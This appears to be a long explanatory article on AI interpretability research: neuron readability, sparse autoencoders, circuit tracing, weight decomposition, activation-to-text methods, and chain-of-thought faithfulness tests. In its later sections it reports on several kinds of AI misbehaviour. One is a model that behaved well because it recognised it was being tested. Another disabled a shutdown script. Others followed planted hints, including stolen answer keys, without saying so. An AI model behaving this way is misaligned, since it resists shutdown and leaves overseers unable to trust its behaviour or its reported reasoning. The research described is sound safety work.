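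Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron in such a model passes one weighted sum through a smoother relative of ReLU and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so its activation can be positive or negative. Cammarata counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles do one main thing, though many also respond to a few closely related things. Another 7% do two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

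### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Cammarata also started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% figure. Part of the difference between the two figures may be real progress, since the models are newer and the tools are better, but the projects also addressed different questions.

OpenAI's figure is the share of neurons whose activations a short description could predict well. A neuron can have a single job and still fail this test if the description is too vague to predict how strongly the neuron will fire, or if the model writing the description misses the pattern. Cammarata's figure depends on a judgement about whether a pole has one main job. It also counts poles rather than neurons, so a neuron that responds to poetry when positive and to dice when negative would count as two poles with one job each.

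What counts as one job is partly a matter of choice. Cammarata's example is a neuron that responds to the Titanic and seemed from his tools' output to have unrelated jobs too. On closer inspection, it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tools didn't show this because they only covered the preceding text. The loan network has the same ambiguity. Its first neuron has an activation of 8 both for someone with an income of 120,000 and a debt of 40,000 and for someone with an income of 80,000 and no debt. One could say that the neuron detects two unrelated groups, rich borrowers and people without debts, or that it has one job, subtracting debt from income.

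The result also depends on whether weak activations count. When the Titanic neuron fires weakly, the text may be about other voyages, or steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose that in a thousand passages it has an activation of 10 on one passage about the Titanic and 0.5 on a hundred passages about ships and engines. The Titanic's share is then

- 1% of the passages on which the neuron fires,
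- 17% of its total activation,
- 80% of its total squared activation, which is closer to what a measure of variance captures, and
- 100% of its strong activations.

The same neuron could count as a Titanic neuron or as a vague one for old technology. Cammarata says that, in small samples, about 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures if you look only at strong activations. He puts little weight on any single score, but included one because early readers of his essay wanted a rough number.

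### What Goodfire measured

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if the model makes little use of them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero every time the model ran. The loss rose by only 2.9%, so on average the model relies mostly on the strongest 7.8%.

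Tigges and colleagues then asked how many functions a neuron has. They traced which earlier parts of the model made it fire and which later parts used its output, and grouped firings that worked the same way into "modes". A neuron that responds to two kinds of text through the same connections therefore has one mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the output. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, but found few modes even in those.

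Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which other models used in three tests. In the first, a model had to distinguish random passages from ones that make a neuron fire, and was right 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test. Few random passages mention any American state, so for a Colorado neuron the description "American states" would probably do almost as well as "Colorado".

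The simulation test is harder. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, then replaced its strong activations with values that another model had predicted token by token from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing the strong activations could repair. In the last test, a model used the descriptions to write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. That would be difficult if the descriptions were only loosely related to what the neurons detect.

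Cammarata and everyone who wrote the companion paper work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in these results. Its core product, according to Longterm Wiki, is a service for looking inside models. But others had reached similar conclusions before the essay appeared. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's computation takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons.

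### Larger models need more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every neuron in a layer is available for every token.

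In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Size range (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
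| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even if every one of these neurons had a perfect one-line description, reading the descriptions for a single token of the largest Gemma model would take more than three days at one per second. A narrower question, such as why the model preferred "Obama" to another surname, should involve far fewer neurons.

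inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves something out. The model has a shared expert that is active for every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If one counts it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. A rule that ranks all the active neurons together needs 12%. These are still small shares, but they are well above 7.8%, and the dense Gemma models need more again.

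The router may also make the neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends only punctuation to an expert, all the neurons in it will look like punctuation neurons. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not checked this in the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. It plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure next.

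### Judging a neuron by its output

Most of these descriptions concern what makes a neuron fire. A neuron can also be described by its effect. When it fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) took this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. The two are otherwise unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An existing automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

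In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure is a share of occasions rather than neurons, so it does not confirm Cammarata's percentages, but it suggests that many neurons that look polysemantic from their inputs have a consistent effect. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

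### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if neurons are mostly readable, superposition may occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks something like it happens in the residual stream of a typical well-trained model but not in its neurons. The stream needs compression much more, because so many neurons pass their results through it. If the neurons used overlapping directions too, she argues, interference would add up to too much noise, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

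Her other evidence comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper she co-authored with Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues in a project led by Goodfire researchers. Their method splits a network's weights into separate working parts. In the MLP layers, they found fewer parts than neurons. If the network had packed extra functions into its neurons, there should have been more parts than neurons.

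Superposition in the stream would still make a model hard to read, because neurons in different layers communicate through the stream. In the three-feature example, a later neuron that detects B also receives −0.5 whenever A is active, even if A is irrelevant to what that neuron does. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such accidental connections interference weights. A large weight can connect two parts of a model that are never active on the same text. Turner and colleagues, writing two months before Cammarata's essay, assumed that neurons are polysemantic, but they note that their point about connections would hold even for a perfect set of features. Knowing what every neuron detects would therefore not show which of its connections matter.

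### How much of a model this explains

Several researchers objected to the conclusions that people drew from Cammarata's essay. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and said the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could know what each of the loan network's two neurons measures without knowing that the network subtracts the second from the first. In a language model, hundreds of thousands of neurons may combine in ways that can't be described by listing what each one measures.

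Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture. In December 2025, his team had already explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular safety problems. Under that approach, readable neurons are useful mainly if they help solve one of those problems.

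Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. He does not oppose the field, and *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes rapid technical progress and a growing number of successes. He called the essay a hunch in October, and that objection is weaker now because Tigges and colleagues have since published measurements. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He agreed with critics that some readers had taken his claims too far and that his findings are not a full solution. He also said that how much combinations of neurons matter remains an open question.

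All the measurements so far also depend on the texts that researchers chose. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability largely to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts written to get around its safety training. A description that is accurate on ordinary text can fail on these.

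In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap studied models that researchers had trained to behave badly in hidden ways. Comparing each neuron with the same neuron before that training helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

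## Learned features and circuits

A network may represent a property as a direction, which is a weighted combination of many activations, so many researchers study groups of neurons instead of single ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can start with a concept, such as "this statement is false", and look for the part of the network that represents it, or they can break the network into parts and then work out what each part does.

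### Probes and activation patching

The usual tool for finding a known concept is a linear probe. Researchers run the model on examples where they know whether the property is present, record the activations a in one layer, and train a small classifier on them:

p = σ(w · a + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and uses the function σ to map the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the property is present, and the weights w give the direction. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the layer contains information about the property.

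A probe can recover information that the network doesn't use. For loan applicants who owe more than 20,000 and earn more than they owe, h1 + h2 = (income − debt) + (debt − 2) = income − 2, with amounts in tens of thousands, so a probe that weights both neurons equally can recover their income exactly. Suppose that everyone over 50 in this group earns more than 65,000 and nobody younger does. The same probe then identifies the over-50s perfectly, although the network never received anyone's age. An applicant with an income of 60,000 and a debt of 30,000 has activations of 3 and 1, and the probe correctly classifies them as under 50. If we add 1 to both activations, the probe's classification changes to over 50, but the network's score is still 2 because the network subtracts the second activation from the first.

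Probes can also find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the kind used on a clock face) using a Fourier transform. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, so few people would have trained a probe for it.

Activation patching tests more directly whether a network uses something. Researchers run the model on two inputs and save the activations from one of the runs. They then repeat the other run with one activation replaced by its saved value, and measure how much the output changes. Here are two loan applicants who both earn 60,000:

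| Run | h1 | h2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of 30,000 (refused) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Debt of 10,000 (approved) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Refused applicant, with h1 from the approved one | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Refused applicant, with h2 from the approved one | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The first neuron accounts for two points of the three-point difference between the applicants, and the second accounts for one. Patching either neuron alone would turn the refusal into an approval.

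This result depends on the pair of inputs. If the approved applicant had earned 80,000 and owed 30,000, h2 would be 1 in both runs, and patching it would change nothing. Someone who tried only that pair might conclude that the second neuron is useless. Patching shows which parts carry the difference between two particular inputs. Averaging over many pairs helps, but the conclusion still covers only inputs that differ in similar ways.

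### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, nobody has to name a concept in advance. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations a from one layer of the first:

f = ReLU(W_e(a − b_d) + b_e)
â = W_d f + b_d
loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of f)

The first line turns the activations into a much longer list f, with one number for each feature. The constants b_d represent a typical activation, which the autoencoder subtracts at the start and adds back at the end, and b_e sets how strong the evidence must be before a feature becomes active. The second line rebuilds the activations as â by multiplying each direction in the table W_d, called the dictionary, by its number in f and adding the results. The loss penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and active features, so training favours describing each activation with only a few features. Developers usually fix the length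 of every direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty on active features by making the directions longer and the numbers in f smaller.

The two parts of the loss conflict. If a single feature is present with strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = 1 − λ/2.

| λ | Best value of f | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
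| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

Any penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the feature's strength, and at λ = 2 the estimate falls to zero. Newer designs reduce this problem, but researchers still have to choose between an accurate description with many active features and a shorter one that leaves more out.

Researchers name features much as they name neurons, by looking at the texts that activate a feature most and the tokens it makes more likely. A language model can write the labels, but in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) generally found human labels more reliable. Human labels can be wrong too. The team studied features that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, uses for arithmetic, where they could check each feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. From ordinary text, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but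 it detected the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They point out that such mistakes must be much more common with vaguer concepts, where nobody can check every case.

More fundamentally, the penalty can change which features the autoencoder finds. Suppose a model represents "US city" and "New York" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and text about New York activates both. Using two dictionary entries adds 2λ to the loss. A single entry pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the activation equally well but adds only √2λ, or about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dedicated New York entry, and the general "US city" entry stops responding to New York. Researchers call this absorption, and Ameisen and colleagues say it produces features like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

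In feature splitting, a general feature breaks up into many specific ones as the dictionary grows. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries had even narrower features. Because researchers choose the size of the dictionary, it is hard to argue that every entry is a natural unit of the model.

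Dictionaries are also incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Their largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. A dictionary of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would work better than other probes on unfamiliar kinds of data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this prediction was mostly false and that sparse autoencoders did similarly poorly at making a model forget something. The team still recommends them for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal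 representation of whether it knows facts about a person. The dictionary of features that a sparse autoencoder learns is a partial list of what one layer represents across a large collection of text. It doesn't show how the model computes or uses those features.

### Tracing one answer through the model

Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs to find out how features interact. These graphs include features inside the model as well as tokens, unlike the token-to-token graphs used to attribute a chatbot's answer.

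The method begins with a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the same activations it receives, but a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features can take the place of the neurons. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

predicted output of layer ℓ = sum over layers k up to ℓ of W_d(k→ℓ) × f_k

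Replacing all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model in this way left its most likely next token unchanged on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy cases, where the original model was more than 80% confident.

An imitation that differs half the time is not good enough for studying a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

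edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program keeps only the most influential parts of the graph. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Finally, a person groups similar features by hand.

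Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model goes through the intermediate step, Texas, or has memorised the answer. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model name a capital. Together, the Texas features and the "name a capital" features make "Austin" likely. The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

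This account describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "name a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "name a capital" features, the model produced words that were not capitals. They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded the California features. When they substituted these for the Texas features in the original Dallas prompt, the model completed it with "Sacramento". This substitution, a form of activation patching, is strong evidence for the intermediate step because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

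However, the tests are less precise than the graphs. Researchers usually change whole groups of features, push their values well past zero, and choose the range of layers where the effect is largest. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

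Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are the successes, and they say even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Many failures come from the fixed attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it also followed "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this mechanism in small attention-only models, so on this prompt the newer method reveals less than the older one. The graph has a similar gap for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. It traces the answer "B" to a feature for the tokens after "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified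 1945 as correct. Other prompts produce mostly error nodes. In one, a request for malware with scrambled spelling, the researchers could not trace the model's refusal back to the words that caused it.

A graph for one prompt shows little about the whole model. The Dallas graph, for example, doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers other two-step questions in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues also looked at the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. This worked for arithmetic, where features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Elsewhere, many of the strongest connections were interference weights, and the team found most of the overall wiring hard to understand. Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn that finding nothing dangerous in a model is only modest evidence that it is safe, because the method could easily have missed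 the relevant computation.

Anthropic has since released the software, described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), so anyone can draw these graphs for some open models.

### Decomposing the weights

Turner and colleagues call weights the most natural global components of a network because they stay the same while activations change with every input. Goodfire also argues for studying weights, because they carry out the computation that produces the activations, and reading the activations does not immediately explain that computation.

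Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any given input, and each should be as simple as possible. In practice, a simple component reads a single direction and writes a single direction.

In the first layer of the loan network, the weights are 1 and −1 into the first neuron and 0 and 1 into the second. We can split these four weights into one component for each neuron. Deleting the second component has the same effect as switching off the second neuron. It changes the score only for applicants who owe more than 20,000, so the component is unnecessary for everyone else. In a large network, a component can spread over many neurons, and we have to find the split by training.

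*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, whose finding about MLP neurons supports the case against superposition there, also decomposes the attention layers of the same small language model. This is an advance because autoencoders and transcoders have struggled with attention. The researchers also drew attribution graphs with weight components as the nodes and interpreted parts of them, according to their summary of the paper. They consider the approach more or less ready for models that people care about, but have not yet shown that it works on one.

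Of all these methods, parameter decomposition comes closest to describing a whole model, since the components are supposed to account for all the weights. But to explain the model, researchers still have to find out what each component does and how the components combine. They also judge which components the network needs by running it on particular texts, so a component that looked unnecessary on all of those texts might matter on another.

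### Translating activations into sentences

Graphs and dictionaries take expertise to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to recover h. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction ĥ is close to the original. The researchers measure success as

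fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, so that the text would start out readable. They also checked whether the copies were using a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

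The method has solved at least one real puzzle. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The evidence is good because they could check the data without relying on the descriptions.

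Many of the descriptions' specific claims are false, however. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes or recurred across neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. People can check claims about a text by reading it, but they cannot check that way whether the model "suspects a trick". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser might infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which sentence.

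A related tool, the activation oracle, answers a specific question about an activation, such as what language the text is in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question could shift their oracles' scores by 10%. They also worry that the question itself can prompt a plausible but invented answer.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents its method as turning a model's thoughts into text, which makes it sound more reliable than the paper's own results suggest. Each description covers one activation at one token, and the researchers say that the method cannot currently reveal the algorithms a model uses. It is also slow, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. This makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

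### Judging methods by their usefulness

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks over the previous year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety and then a proxy task, which is a test on today's models that objectively measures progress towards that goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting the model and reading its written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only if those fail. The team thinks it would have learned more from its work on sparse autoencoders if it had used proxy tasks earlier, because lower reconstruction error seemed to show progress even though nobody knew how low it had to be for any particular purpose.

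*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested and subtracted it, a technique called steering. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in roughly 8% of cases. The paper emphasises that sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

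In another case, DeepMind's researchers didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

Success on a proxy task shows that a method works for that task. The steering result showed that Anthropic's tests had given too favourable a picture of Sonnet 4.5, but it didn't explain how the model decides what to do or show whether it would behave the same way outside those tests. Nanda accepts this limitation. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* takes the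 opposite view. It argues that biologists have made progress with indirect and imperfect measurements of living things, whereas AI researchers can measure every activation and repeat any experiment. That access is an advantage, but the Anthropic team had it too and was satisfied with only about a quarter of its graphs.

Some critics think the pragmatic approach will make deep understanding less likely. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that nobody could have predicted the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods have to compete with easier ones that ignore the model's internals, so the research that survives is whatever scores well, even if it explains little. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should keep doing curiosity-driven work, but replies that a proxy task can test understanding. For instance,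 researchers can use an explanation to predict something surprising about the model and then check the prediction.

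## When a model explains itself in words

Reading what a model writes about its own decisions is much easier than tracing circuits, but it helps only if the text matches what the model did. A language model can write a chain of thought before its answer, a justification after it, or a report on its own internal state, and each is faithful under a different condition.

Suppose a lender asks a chatbot to decide on a loan application. Before answering, the chatbot writes "Income exceeds debt by only 20,000, so refuse". This text can influence the decision. It is faithful if it includes the considerations that led to the refusal.

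Suppose a lender has a chatbot decide on a loan application, then asks it for a letter explaining the decision to the applicant. The letter cannot have caused the decision, because it was written afterward, but it is still faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the decision. If the letter cites the applicant's income, for example, the lender can check this by changing the income in the application and seeing whether the decision changes.

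Someone might also ask the chatbot whether it was "thinking about" the applicant's age. The answer is faithful only if it depends on the chatbot's internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different answer. A correct answer may still not be faithful, because the chatbot could have guessed it from what chatbots usually do.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to (A), the hint probably caused it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

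*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this kind of test to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that models followed planted cues without mentioning them. That year, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. Those experiments predate today's reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought.

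Anthropic ran the test on reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint and questions from two standard exams. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it learned to exploit them but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

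Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 changed answers. Individual models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's size hardly predicted its rate, but the kind of hint affected it a lot.

| What the hint claims | Changed answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
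| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata includes this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for faithfulness in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure of 39%. Young's more explicit hints may explain part of the difference, and the choice of grading model may explain another part. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication on thirty models, used two models to grade the same R1 transcripts. Claude 3 Opus's grades put R1 close to Anthropic's figure, while the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 judged R1 far more faithful.

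The graders disagreed, for example, about a question in which an 87-year-old woman refuses insulin. The hint was grading code that accepts only option B, which was to ask a court to appoint a guardian. R1's reasoning contains a long argument that the woman is competent and that the hospital should respect her refusal. The reasoning returns to the code several times and at one point switches to the answer it accepts, but ends in favor of respecting her refusal. R1 still answered B. The explanation it gave with the answer described a guardian as prudent because of her age and isolation, and did not mention the code.

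Someone who read only that explanation could not have known about the hint. Young found a similar gap in all 12 models. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers normally leave out most of the reasoning. The gap matters to users because the newest commercial models show them at most a summary of the reasoning.

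Anthropic had reported that some of its recent models hardly used hints any more, which would make the test useless. In the replication, every Claude model tested still followed hints, including Claude Fable 5, though less often when the hint was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most models and rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly open about them. The graders saw only summaries for these models, so the summarising may explain some of the omissions.

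All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points after the researchers removed questions that the models sometimes got right without help. An influence is therefore harder to see when the answer is correct, which is also when people have less reason to look for one.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since any short text must leave out most of a transformer's computation. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. A chain of thought can also omit the hint without saying anything false. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a hint can influence many small choices in the reasoning, each of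 which looks plausible. The objection is fair as a point about definitions, but an applicant would hardly be satisfied with an incomplete explanation that left out the role of their race.

### When the model needs the text

A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out before it produces the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back in, so the text is part of the computation.

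METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested in 2025 whether this makes the text more reliable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave models maths problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took work to decipher, such as one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs, the model could not have deciphered the clue without writing out the steps. Only three of those chains of thought plausibly omitted both the steps and any mention of the clue.

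METR accepted either one as faithful. Under the stricter rule that the text must mention the clue, models often failed even on difficult clues. The text was still useful, because a second model given the problem and the reasoning but not the clue detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may also have made them more likely to mention the clues.

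*LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, by Dhoot, reports a similar pattern in 11 newer models. Simple hints stated the answer, while complex hints required a calculation, such as numbering the alphabet from A = 0, adding X and D, and taking the remainder after dividing by 4, which gives 2, or option C. GPT-5.5 chose the option given by a simple hint, without acknowledging the hint, 38 percentage points more often than it chose that option with no hint. For complex hints, the increase was at most 5 points in any model.

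Models differ in what they need to write down. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without written steps, but most of the others could not. Models also write steps they don't need. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested individual steps in 16 models and found that general-purpose ones, such as GPT-5.4, needed fewer than 18% of their steps to judge a text's sentiment or solve school maths problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, needed 74–88% of its steps on five of six tasks.

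Even when a model cannot answer without writing out its reasoning, the written reasoning may leave out something important. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis. The model may have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but then take the patient's age into account without mentioning it.

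To measure such influences, they compare how often the model reaches the correct diagnosis with and without a given fact about the patient:

R = (rate with the fact − rate without it) / rate with the fact

Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40% when it isn't. R is then 0.2, so sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers, and the reasoning should mention it at least that often. If only 1% of the correct answers have reasoning that mentions sex, the score is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, where 1 is a pass.

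On a difficult thyroid-disease task, Bürger and colleagues kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the diagnosis without written reasoning. Sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. This is consistent with METR's result, because METR's models had to work out the clue in writing. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to be reliable only when the model needs many consecutive steps to process the influence.

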